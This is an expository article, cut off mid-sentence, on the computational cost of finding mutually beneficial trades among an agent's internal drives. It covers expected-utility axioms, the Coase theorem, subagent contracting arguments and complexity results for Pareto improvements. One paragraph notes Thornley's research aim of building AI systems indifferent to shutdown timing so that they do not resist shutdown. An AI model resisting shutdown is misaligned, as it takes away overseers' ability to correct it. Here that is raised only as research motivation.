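# The Computational Cost of Finding Mutually Beneficial Trades Among an Agent's Drives

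## Drives, trades and the cost of search

The computational cost of finding mutually beneficial trades among an agent's drives is the calculation and communication needed for those drives to agree on an arrangement that suits them better than the present one. The topic combines decision theory, the study of consistent choice, with computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It starts from a model in which a single agent consists of several drives, which are components with their own preferences and are often called subagents in the literature.

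Consider a person with three drives, for income, rest and company, and three free blocks of time each weekend. At present a paid shift takes up Saturday morning, rest takes Saturday evening, and friends come round on Sunday evening. But the Sunday shift pays more, a lie-in on Saturday morning would do more good than an evening on the sofa, and more friends are free on Saturday night. The drives rank the blocks like this:

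| Drive | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sunday evening | Saturday morning (now) | Saturday evening |
| Rest | Saturday morning | Saturday evening (now) | Sunday evening |
| Company | Saturday evening | Sunday evening (now) | Saturday morning |

The present timetable is the status quo, the arrangement that stands unless the drives agree to change it. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one drive better off and none worse off. An arrangement is Pareto optimal if it admits no Pareto improvement, and individually rational if it leaves no drive worse off than under the status quo. (To say that a drive "accepts" or "blocks" a change is shorthand for where the change falls in that drive's ranking.)

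No swap between two drives improves this weekend, because each swap leaves one drive with its worst block. If all three trade blocks at once, every drive gets its best. The person could live with the worse timetable for years because they never thought of the better one.

### What coherent choice requires

The drives' rankings do not by themselves determine what the person as a whole prefers. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) treats such an agent as a committee that changes its state only when the change makes no member worse off. In one example, a committee choosing a pizza has one member who cares only about getting pepperoni and another who cares only about getting mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a one-topping pizza for one with both. It will not swap one topping for the other, so it keeps whichever it has.

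Preferences like these are incomplete because they neither rank the two options nor treat them as equally good. An indifferent agent would be willing to switch back and forth between the options, and would prefer whichever one came in a slightly larger helping. But here the member who wants mushrooms blocks the move to pepperoni no matter how much pepperoni is offered.

Wentworth's argument extends beyond the pizza example to any cycle-free preferences over a finite set of options, meaning that the agent never prefers B to A, C to B and then A to C. Some committee of utility-maximising members, acting only by unanimous consent, will reproduce such preferences exactly. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed, which is two in the pizza example.

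Expected-utility coherence is a stricter standard. An agent meets it by choosing as if it were maximising the expected value of one utility function. The options now include lotteries, which fix the probabilities of outcomes instead of one outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent meets the standard exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents along these lines:

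- Completeness: of any two options, the agent holds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. An agent that breaks this rule may pay to trade in a circle and end up where it began, minus the money.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
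- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with some third option.

Given all four axioms, there is a function u over outcomes such that the agent always favours the lottery with the higher expected utility, EU = Σ pₖu(oₖ), where pₖ is the probability of outcome oₖ. In the Encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must score 3/4. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so the axioms don't make one unit of the rest drive's utility equal to one unit of the income drive's, and an agent cannot simply add its drives' utilities together.

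If every drive on a committee satisfies all four axioms, the committee inherits transitivity, independence and a suitably restated form of continuity, but not completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a converse in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*. Under a technical condition on the set of prizes, preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness correspond to a set of utility functions, and one lottery ranks above another only when all the functions agree. A unanimous committee therefore differs from a single expected-utility maximiser only in leaving some pairs of lotteries unranked.

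Whether an agent ought to have those rankings is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires completeness, and most decision theorists require only that an agent could fill the gaps in its rankings without violating the other axioms. One argument is that an agent's drives will fill the gaps anyway by trading with one another.

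### The Coase theorem and its free search

Economists' standard account of when parties trade their way to an efficient result goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). Its main example is a cattle-raiser whose herd damages a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays $3 in damages for keeping that steer. If it does not, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to remove it, so he forgoes $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him, so the herd ends up the same size.

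The general claim is the Coase theorem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, defends a version in which rational parties who face no transaction costs will allocate resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. Under further assumptions, including that wealth does not limit what people can offer, they reach the same allocation from every starting point. Medema finds dozens of published statements of the theorem, many inconsistent with one another. Part of the trouble is that transaction costs are hard to define, as Lü (2025) notes in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*.

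On Medema's own strict reading, transaction costs are zero only if information is free, meaning that everyone knows everything about everyone else. The parties would then correct any inefficiency instantaneously. But even with full information, they would still have to search for the correction. The three weekend drives could know one another's rankings perfectly and still have to work through combinations of blocks before finding the three-way move.

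Outside the idealised case a good deal can stop a trade. Coase listed what a market transaction involves: discovering whom to deal with, telling them so and on what terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that the other side honours it. For drives, the obstacles come to four:

- Search: the drives have not found the trade.
- Strategic use of private information: a drive may exaggerate its losses to get a better deal.
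- Haggling: drives that agree on making a trade may still fight over how to divide the gain.
- Enforcement: a drive may take its share and then go back on its part.

Suppose that drives always report their preferences truthfully, keep every agreement, and accept any improvement without holding out for more. The only remaining obstacle is the computation needed to find trades. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that private information can block worthwhile trades even between two parties, does not apply here because the problem it identifies arises from incentives. Few people's motives meet these conditions, but if trades still go unmade under them, the cause must be the difficulty of search.

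The separation is not perfectly clean. In *The Problem of Externality*, Dahlman (1979) sorted transaction costs into search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement. He then argued that all three are really one, because each comes from a lack of information. Part of the bargaining and decision cost remains under the stipulation that drives are truthful, because they still have to work out whether a proposed deal suits them all. That work counts as search. The stipulation removes the effort of getting the better of one another.

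Dahlman also pointed out that if the cost of bargaining counts among the constraints, nearly every outcome is Pareto optimal. For example, a laundry owner might put up with smoke from a steel mill because bargaining it away would cost more than clean linen is worth. The smoky outcome is then optimal, and Dahlman put the unwelcome general conclusion as "if it exists it must be optimal". Applied to drives, this reasoning would make every undiscovered trade one not worth discovering. "Pareto optimal" therefore has to be defined as if search took no resources, so that an arrangement admits an improvement whenever a better one exists, even if the agent lacks the resources to find it. Medema recommends using the Coase theorem in a similar way, as a benchmark against which to examine departures. Whether a search is worth the computation is a separate question, and the agent may not be able to answer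 it beforehand, just as the laundry owner might overestimate the cost of bargaining and put up with the smoke unnecessarily.

### Measuring search

Complexity theorists count computation in elementary steps, such as comparing two numbers, and communication in bits, the yes-or-no signals that the parties exchange. They count the two separately because either can be the bottleneck. Drives have to convey their preferences however much computing power they have, and they still have to calculate once they know everything about one another.

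The important measure is how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the problem's description. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it multiplies each time n increases by one, as 2ⁿ does. For example, a person might have sixty possible changes to their week, each of which they can adopt or reject. If n is sixty, a method that needs n³ steps finishes in about a fifth of a millisecond at a billion steps a second. Trying every combination takes 2⁶⁰ steps, or roughly 36 years. With a hundred changes, the first method takes a millisecond and the second some 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could exhaustively search only about ten more changes in the same time. A problem is tractable if some polynomial method solves it.

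A problem can have a huge number of combinations and still be tractable. Twenty drives can share out twenty blocks of time, one each, in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, but there is a quick method. Each drive points to the holder of its favourite block, which may be itself. Following the pointers eventually leads round in a circle. Each drive in the circle receives the block it pointed to and leaves with it, and the process repeats with the remaining drives and blocks. After at most twenty rounds no Pareto improvement remains, provided no drive ranks two blocks equally. In the weekend example, the first circle contains all three drives, so the method finds the better timetable in one round.

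Other problems seem to have no such shortcut, and theorists sort them into classes. P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial method can answer. NP contains those where a quick check can confirm a "yes", given the right evidence. "Does this timetable admit a Pareto improvement?" is in NP if each drive can compare two timetables quickly, because the improved timetable is sufficient evidence. coNP contains the questions where a quick check can confirm a "no", given the right evidence. "Is this timetable Pareto optimal?" is in coNP under the same condition, since a single improvement refutes it, but a "yes" may have no short proof. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and coNP-complete if it is among the hardest in coNP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that NP-hard problems have no polynomial method, but nobody has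 proved it.

The usual way to prove a problem hard is a reduction, a fast procedure that turns every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. One known hard problem is deciding whether a list of whole numbers with an even total can be split into two groups with equal sums. In the reduction, each number becomes a block of hours to be divided between two drives, which both value a block by its length. The status quo is some other plan, worth half an hour less to each drive than half the total. With blocks of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 hours, the total is 30, so the status quo is worth 14.5 to each drive. Because block lengths are whole numbers, a division leaves neither drive worse off only if both get exactly 15, as when one gets 6 and 9 and the other gets 3, 5 and 7. An improvement therefore exists exactly when an equal split does. A fast method for finding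 improvements in every case of this kind would give a fast method for the equal-split problem, and therefore for every problem in NP.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no method is both fast and correct on every instance, but most instances, or all those a particular agent ever meets, may still be easy. The equal-split problem, for example, is easy when the numbers are modest, as the hours in a week are. An agent can keep a table of the totals it can reach and update it block by block, which takes a few thousand steps for twenty blocks. The problem becomes hard only when the numbers are many digits long. NP-hardness also doesn't necessarily rule out fast methods that come close to the best trade, and it applies to whole families of problems, not to a single fixed case.

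A method can count as tractable and still take too long to use. One that takes n¹⁰ steps is polynomial, but with sixty changes it would run for about nineteen years at a billion steps per second. Lower bounds on communication are firmer in one respect than findings of tractability or intractability, since they usually hold whether or not P equals NP.

How much computation and communication do honest, cooperative drives need to make every trade that would benefit them? Is it so much that an agent with limited time and memory can never reach expected-utility coherence?

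## The argument that trading drives become one utility maximiser

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth saw no reason for a unanimous committee to become a single utility maximiser. No series of trades can return such a committee to its starting point with less money, and Wentworth argued that competition and natural selection usually require no more than this. The main example was an efficient financial market. Nobody can reliably drain money from it, yet it has no utility function of its own, because the trades it accepts depend on how wealth is spread among the traders. Two markets with the same prices can therefore respond differently to the same offer.

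But a committee that never throws anything away can still miss gains. Suppose one change to a weekend costs the rest drive an hour and brings in £20, while another costs £10 and frees up two hours. The rest drive blocks the extra work and the income drive blocks the extra free time. Together, the two changes would have left the person £10 and one hour better off. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, persuaded Wentworth that the members of a committee would make contracts with one another to capture gains that their vetoes now block. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, credit Soares with the idea and withdraw the earlier conclusion. Their argument has four steps:

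1. Drives that can each veto a change leave some options unranked.
2. If the unranked options form a pattern called strong incompleteness, some contract makes every drive better off on average.
3. The drives keep signing such contracts until none remains.
4. A utility function can describe any preferences that are free of strong incompleteness.

### A contract over pizza

John and David have to share a pizza, and their utilities are as follows:

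| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with a plain cheese pizza and receive three offers, each to swap the pizza they are holding for one picked at random. They swap only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy the least of the three and David likes it the most, so one of them vetoes any swap between anchovy and either of the others. This leaves anchovy unranked against both mushroom and pepperoni. A utility function can't represent these preferences by giving unranked toppings the same utility, because mushroom and pepperoni would then both equal anchovy, and therefore each other, even though John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

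Before any offers arrive, the two could sign a contract. John gives up the veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up the veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Whether both gain depends on the offers. If mushroom rarely comes up, David gains almost nothing from John's concession but still loses anchovy pizzas to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the pair draw lots on signing to decide which concessions take effect, with the odds set so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before.

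Suppose, for instance, that each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings other than cheese. The right odds are then for John to concede always and David two times in three:

| Final result | No contract | Both always concede | John always, David 2/3 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 14/64 | 19/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 9/64 | 7/64 | 9/64 |
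| Sausage | 37/64 | 37/64 | 37/64 |
| David's expected utility | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| John's expected utility | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.28 |

The randomised contract turns three mushroom pizzas in every 64 into pepperoni and changes nothing else. Both drives prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain.

### Why the contracting stops at a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if there are three options A, B and C such that the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The same method works in general. The agent adds a preference for C over A with probability p and for B over C with probability q. Raising p makes the agent end with C more often, and raising q makes it do so less often. Both effects are continuous, so one of the probabilities can be set to 1 and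 the other chosen to keep C as frequent as it was at the start. This shifts some of the probability of ending with A to B.

An agent holding B may later accept different offers than it would if it held A, which complicates the argument. Wentworth and Lorell expect the shift from A to B to remain an improvement if each drive values an option partly for what it can later be exchanged for. They present the argument as a sketch for others to make rigorous.

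To prove the fourth step, suppose X and Y are unranked and Z is better than X. The agent must rank Z against Y, because otherwise its preferences would be strongly incomplete. Y cannot be better than Z, because Y would then be better than X too, so Z is better than Y. An option that is better than one of two unranked options is therefore better than both, and by the same reasoning an option that is worse than one is worse than both. The options therefore fall into tiers, and numbering the tiers from the bottom gives a utility function. For example, when David's concession fails to take effect, pepperoni and anchovy stay unranked, but they can share a tier because every other topping is either better than both or worse than both.

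Only preferences without strong incompleteness are stable, because with any others the drives could still agree to a contract that benefits them all. But adding options can undo this stability. If someone adds a slightly larger pepperoni pizza to the menu, David and John both prefer it to the ordinary one, but as a pair they rank neither pepperoni pizza against anchovy. Their preferences are strongly incomplete again, so they need another contract. An agent that keeps meeting new options has to keep looking for new contracts.

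### Weighted sums and shifting weights

Expected-utility coherence also requires the agent to rank lotteries, not just toppings. Critch and Russell's argument about merging agents, in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), covers lotteries. Two parties choose a policy for a machine that will act for them both. A policy specifies what the machine does after every possible series of observations. Each policy is a point on a graph with one party's expected utility on each axis. The parties may also choose between policies by lottery, which gives them every point on the straight line between any two points, so the set of available points is convex.

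At any Pareto-optimal point, a straight line can touch the edge of a convex set and leave the whole set on one side. The slope of that line corresponds to a pair of weights, w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, and the policy at that point maximises

w₁E[U₁] + w₂E[U₂].

If the parties have the same beliefs, this is the expected value of a single utility function, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The merged agent then maximises expected utility, as the economist John Harsanyi had already shown.

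Suppose sausage is unavailable, and give David's utility a weight of w and John's a weight of 1 − w. Anchovy scores 1 + 2w, pepperoni 3 − w and mushroom 2 − w. The pair choose anchovy if w is above 2/3 and pepperoni if it is below, and they never choose mushroom. The weights set the exchange rate between drives, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't specify. The geometry guarantees that suitable weights exist for each Pareto-optimal policy, but the drives still have to agree permanently on one policy, and therefore on its weights.

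The argument fails without lotteries. Suppose three options give two drives utilities of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). None is a Pareto improvement on another, yet no weights favour the compromise, because one of the extremes always scores at least 5. Tossing a coin between the extremes gives each drive 5 on average, so drives that accept lotteries would not settle for 4. (Allowing lotteries also affects how hard it is to compute an improvement.)

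Fixed weights are enough only if the drives have the same expectations. Andrew Critch showed this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) with the example of a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No fixed weights lead to this policy. If the weights add up to 1, the robot always gives Alice the cake when her weight is above 2/3, always gives it to Bob when her weight is below 1/3, and always splits it in between. At either threshold, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to one of the owners, but it is the same owner whichever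 colour the robot sees.

Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine later observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thought the cake was nine times as likely to be red as Bob did, then seeing a red cake shifts the ratio to nine to one in Alice's favour, which is enough for her to get all of it. If they share the same beliefs, the ratio doesn't change. Among a person's drives, a cautious one would gain influence whenever the dangers it had predicted occurred.

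The result is still a single maximiser in a formal sense. It acts as if a coin toss at the start had settled both how the world works and whose utility counts, though Critch calls the coin a fiction. Wentworth and Lorell say that differing beliefs remain an open problem for their argument, and suggest that bets or insurance might solve it. Critch's policy is effectively such a bet, provided the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree.

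### Can an agent keep its gaps and miss nothing?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid missing gains. Thornley hopes to design AI systems that have no preference between shutting down earlier and later, so that they do not resist being shut down. Whether incomplete preferences can last matters a good deal to that plan. Thornley thinks the pizza committee misses gains because it judges each swap in isolation. Under Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, an agent compares whole series of trades. It never chooses one series if another would leave it at least as well off by every one of its utility functions and better off by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the series that remain.

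Suppose John and David hold mushroom and know that they can get pepperoni only by accepting anchovy first. Under the Caprice Rule they take the anchovy, because keeping the mushroom would be worse for both than getting pepperoni. They may then stop at anchovy or continue to pepperoni. Neither choice leaves them with an option that is worse for both than another they could have had, and anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked.

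Wentworth replied that agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain series of offers as a lottery, and may have no preference between that lottery and what it has. Someone torn between accountancy and music needn't choose music just because it has a small chance of leading to an accountancy job that pays a dollar more. If an agent doesn't know that a better series of trades was available, its loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

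An unaware agent of this sort has failed to find a trade. Thornley's answer therefore explains why its preferences might remain incomplete, but the agent still misses the gain from that trade. Following the Caprice Rule also takes a lot of searching. Thirty offers that the agent can each accept or refuse produce up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, series of trades.

Petersen (2023) proved formal versions of this objection in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable when it chooses, and picks any of them that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. An agent that follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee. This holds for decision problems of any size, including ones with uncertain outcomes, and the agent never has to choose against its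 own preferences.

Wentworth suspected that such an agent would still behave as if its preferences were complete, since it picks a plan at the outset and then follows it. But Petersen pointed out that a single choice reveals little about preferences. An agent that picks anchovy over pepperoni today may do the opposite tomorrow. If the pepperoni pizza were slightly larger, an indifferent agent would choose it, but an agent with incomplete preferences might still pick either.

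Unforeseen options can make the agent's past choices restrict its later ones, but Petersen proved a limit to this for cases where there are no chance events and both preference and comparability are transitive. The options then fall into classes, and the agent can compare two options if and only if they are in the same class. The agent will always have at least as many options to choose among arbitrarily as there are classes.

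Petersen's theorems refute the general claim that an agent must complete its preferences to avoid missing gains, but they are compatible with the weighted-sum argument. If an agent's drives share beliefs and the agent can foresee all its choices and use lotteries, then any plan that can't be improved maximises one weighted sum across all those choices. The agent could have picked a plan with different weights, but once it has picked one, it acts like a single maximiser for as far ahead as it has looked. Gaps in its preferences do the most damage beyond that point. For example, it may trade an hour's rest for £10 on one occasion and refuse £20 for an hour on another, missing a gain that a plan covering both would have caught.

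Petersen also distinguishes a single agent with incomplete preferences from a group of drives, and sees collusion between drives as a major obstacle to building such an agent out of them. Honest drives that keep their agreements would have strong reason to collude.

### Contracts that come too late

Petersen gives the example of an agent that must choose between two paths and cannot go back. One path leads to A, and the other leads to a choice between B and an improved version of A. If the agent believes that the second path leads only to B, which it cannot rank against A, it may take the first path and learn too late that it could have had the improved A. An agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake, so Petersen attributes the loss to ignorance rather than to incomplete preferences.

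Delay can ruin a contract even when every option is still open. Suppose John and David think of their contract only after the first of the three offers. If they now hold mushroom, John loses on balance by conceding, because the pair would accept pepperoni directly and the concession only exposes John to anchovy. If they hold anchovy, David's concession can only hurt David, and John's never applies. If they hold pepperoni or sausage, neither concession makes any difference. The contract would have benefited both of them before the first offer, but now it doesn't in any of these cases. The contract works like insurance, which people have to buy before they know who will need to claim. Drives that search too slowly can therefore lose an improvement permanently, even if they are willing to cooperate.

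### Coalitions that do not merge

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objected in 2025 that a weighted sum is too rigid a way to combine agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in direct proportion to how much they get. A weighted sum gives all of it to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the cake, and the smallest incentive could decide the outcome. Alice and Bob might want the merged agent to value fairness, but no choice of weights can add that. Ngo instead proposes "coalitional agency", in which the members agree on a decision procedure that leaves each of them some control. One might cut the cake and the other choose, or they might vote, or bid for the right to carry out a plan.

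This example depends heavily on the utilities being proportional. In Critch's version, where half a cake is worth 20 and a whole one 30, equal weights lead to an even split. Even with proportional utilities, Alice may benefit from an agreement to give all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, if she is as likely as Bob to be that person. Other critics replied that if a merger falls short of the Pareto frontier, both parties would want a better one.

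Ngo responded that such deals fail under less idealised conditions, because each party has a reason to exaggerate what it would give up and the loser has a reason to back out. Drives that are honest and keep their agreements avoid both problems, but another of Ngo's objections still applies to them. To bargain over outcomes, the drives must specify what to do in every situation that might arise, which Ngo considers deeply intractable for any realistic agent. Agreeing on a procedure instead takes much less foresight, but the drives may then miss improvements that a full plan would have included.

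Wentworth and Lorell argue that an improving contract exists wherever preferences are strongly incomplete, and they take for granted that the drives can find one. The only reason they allow for the drives ending up with a worse arrangement than they could have had is "some kind of bargaining breakdown". Assuming that the drives can find a contract is harmless with five toppings, since there are only sixty ways to assign toppings to A, B and C, and a person could check them all in a few minutes. But nobody could list the 2⁶⁰ versions of a week with sixty possible changes, let alone work out how often each would occur under a given contract.

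Wentworth and Lorell come close to the problem of computational cost when they discuss economics. Most economists deny that real markets behave like a single agent. If those economists are right, some contracts would benefit all the traders, and anyone who arranged them could charge for the service, so Wentworth and Lorell ask why those economists are not rich. They expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to laypeople, and marketing them. Perhaps nobody has found the contracts, also, because finding them would take more computation than anyone has available.

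## Deciding whether any improvement on the status quo exists

In the simplest search problem, a group of drives already holds a fixed set of items between them, such as the free blocks of time in a week. Each drive has an additive valuation, meaning it gives every item a number and values a bundle at the sum of those numbers. The problem is to decide whether the drives can reallocate the items so that at least one gains and none loses.

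Finding some Pareto-optimal allocation is easy. If each item goes to the drive that values it most, the drives' utilities add up to the highest possible total. A Pareto improvement would raise that total, so there can't be one. With five drives and sixty items, this requires checking only 300 numbers. The drives' utility scales are arbitrary, but although rescaling them may change which allocation this method finds, the result is always Pareto-optimal. *On Pareto-Optimal and Fair Allocations with Personalized Bi-Valued Utilities* (Jin and Tao, 2025) mentions an even simpler method, which is to give everything to one drive. If that drive values every item, any change would leave it worse off.

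The other drives would veto this, since they would lose all they have. The drives need an allocation that is individually rational as well as Pareto optimal. *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* (Aziz, Biró and colleagues, 2016) shows that finding one is at least as hard as testing whether the status quo is optimal. Suppose the drives had a fast method for finding such an allocation and applied it to the status quo. If any drive ended up better off, the status quo was not optimal. Otherwise, every drive was exactly as well off as before, so the status quo gave the same utilities as an optimal allocation and was itself optimal. The method would therefore also be a fast test of optimality, a problem that is coNP-complete even for two drives.

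### A trade that depends on an equal split

The proof for two drives is another reduction from the equal-split problem. Drive 1 holds a special item worth 5 to itself and 5.5 to drive 2. Drive 2 holds three ordinary items, which both drives value alike and which are worth 10 altogether. The table shows the most promising trades for two different sets of ordinary items:

| Ordinary items | Given in exchange for the special item | Drive 1 (now 5) | Drive 2 (now 10) |
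|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 5 | The 5 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 3, 3 and 4 | The 4 | 4 | 11.5 |
| 3, 3 and 4 | Both 3s | 6 | 9.5 |

If the ordinary items are worth 2, 3 and 5, drive 2 can give drive 1 exactly 5 in exchange and gain half a unit overall. If they are worth 3, 3 and 4, drive 2 must give either too little to compensate drive 1 or too much to benefit itself. Moving only ordinary items never helps, because whatever one drive gains the other loses. An improvement therefore exists exactly when some of the ordinary items add up to 5, which is half their total. The same construction works for any list of whole numbers with an even total.

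There may be no short proof that the status quo is optimal, which matters for Wentworth and Lorell's argument. Drives that have signed every contract that improves on the status quo may have no practical way to know that none remain, and so no clear reason to stop looking.

### Why two drives can usually manage

Aziz and colleagues call the two-drive problem "weakly" coNP-complete because, like the equal-split problem, it is hard only when the numbers are very long. For a few drives with modest whole-number values, they use the same kind of table, but with an entry for every combination of utilities the drives could reach. They then check whether any final combination improves on the status quo. For n drives, the table has at most (W + 1)ⁿ entries, where W is the highest total utility that any allocation achieves.

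Suppose there are sixty items and each drive scores every item from 0 to 10, so that W is at most 600. At a billion steps a second, the upper limits are roughly:

| Drives | Entries in the table | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 361,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 217 million | 39 seconds |
| 4 | 130 billion | 9 hours |
| 5 | 78 trillion | 9 months |
| 10 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 120 trillion years |

Finer scores also require more computation. Scoring from 0 to 100 instead makes the table about a hundred times larger for two drives and a thousand times larger for three.

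In the hard cases with two drives, the possible gain is tiny. The only possible gain in the construction is half a unit, which is less than one part in 10²⁹ of what drive 2 already has if the numbers are thirty digits long. An agent with two drives and additive values can find large gains in polynomial time. Finding the best deal for drive 2 that leaves drive 1 no worse off is a version of the knapsack problem, and standard methods get within any chosen percentage of the best answer in polynomial time. If some trade would raise drive 2's utility by 2%, a method accurate to 1% will find a trade that raises it. The agent can then swap the drives' roles and search for gains to drive 1.

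### More drives, and slightly richer values

With many drives, small numbers no longer make the problem easy. When each drive holds one item and wants only one, the pointing method from the weekend example, with a small adjustment for ties, settles the question quickly. But Aziz and colleagues proved that when each drive starts with two items, the test is strongly coNP-complete, meaning it is hard even when all the numbers are small. In their construction, some drives must each swap their two items for another pair that adds up to a particular target. The rest form a chain in which either every drive trades or none does, so an improvement has to meet every target at once. The test is also strongly coNP-complete if the drives use only three different values.

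The problem becomes easy again when every drive sorts the blocks of a week into good and poor, and all drives share one value for good blocks and another for poor ones. An improvement then exists exactly when some drive that holds a poor block could have one more good block while every other drive keeps at least as many good blocks as it has now. This is a matching problem, which standard maximum-flow algorithms can solve with at most one run per drive. Every improvement increases the number of blocks held by drives that consider them good, so the drives reach an optimum after at most as many improvements as there are blocks.

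Jin and Tao asked what happens if the drives disagree about how much better a good block is. Suppose the rest drive counts a good block as worth two poor ones, and the income drive counts it as worth three. Rest can then give income a good block in return for two poor ones. Rest breaks even and income gains the value of one poor block. If all the ratios are whole numbers, Jin and Tao proved, there are only two basic kinds of trade to look for:

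- One drive gives away a block that it considers poor to a drive that considers it good, and gets a suitable block back.
- One drive gives up a good block for several poor ones, as in the example.

In either kind of improvement, good blocks may pass through a chain of other drives. If any improvement exists, then one of these two kinds exists, and a computer can find it in polynomial time by tracing paths from drive to drive.

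Fractional ratios make the test coNP-complete, even if the drives have only two different ratios. Suppose a good block is worth 4/3 of a poor one to one drive and very slightly more to another. The first can give three good blocks for four poor ones and break even, which leaves the second with a small gain. No smaller exchange between them works. For instance, a drive that gave one good block would need two poor ones in return, which would leave the other worse off. With many drives, the good blocks that one drive gives up may have to go to three different drives, each of which needs to collect three from different givers. An improvement then requires a group of drives in which all these numbers match exactly, and finding such a group is NP-hard.

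### When drives know only their rankings

Deciding whether an improvement exists is easier when the drives' values are lexicographic, meaning that each item is worth more to a drive than all the items it ranks lower put together, as with values of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. To avoid a loss, such a drive must receive something at least as good for every item it gives up. The test draws an arrow from each item to every other item that its holder likes at least as much. Aziz and colleagues proved that an improvement exists exactly when some arrows form a loop in which at least one arrow points to an item the holder likes more. The test takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

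Looking for a circle of trades in which each drive gives up one item for another it ranks higher is also useful when drives can rank items but can't put numbers on them. If there is such a circle, making those trades is an improvement whatever the numbers are. If there is none, the status quo is optimal for at least some numbers that fit the rankings. It is optimal for all of them only if, in addition, no drive could swap two of its items for one that it ranks above both.

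Suppose two drives rank four blocks of time in the same order. Drive 1 holds the first and fourth, and drive 2 holds the second and third. There is no circle, but drive 2 might prefer the first block to both of its own:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Drive 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

With these values, giving drive 2 the first block in return for the second and third raises drive 1 from 7 to 8 and drive 2 from 7 to 10. If drive 2 valued the first block at 6 as well, the same swap would leave it worse off.

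An agent can therefore quickly check whether its drives' rankings are enough to determine if an improvement exists. The hard cases, where the answer depends on the drives' numerical values, are difficult to avoid if the drives want much the same things. Aziz and colleagues point out that when all the rankings are identical, an allocation can be optimal for every set of values only if one drive holds nearly everything and each of the others has at most one item. Any more balanced division might allow an improvement, and finding out would require comparing the values themselves.

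### How lotteries help

When the ordinary items are worth 3, 3 and 4, a lottery improves on the status quo even though no trade does. Drive 2 gets the special item, and a coin toss decides which drive gets each ordinary item. Drive 1's expected value stays at 5, and drive 2's is 5.5 + 5 = 10.5. This works whatever the ordinary items are worth, whether or not they can be split equally.

A single coin toss is enough. Drive 1 can take one of the 3s for certain and toss for the 4. It ends up with 3 or 7, and drive 2 correspondingly with 12.5 or 8.5. Whichever way the coin lands, one of them is worse off than under the status quo, so they have to agree before the toss and keep to the agreement afterwards.

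Lotteries make every additive problem of this kind tractable. If a drive's values are additive, its expected utility depends only on its chance of getting each item. Write xᵢⱼ for the probability that drive i gets item j, vᵢⱼ for the value of that item to it, and sᵢ for its utility under the status quo. The drives need to choose the probabilities that

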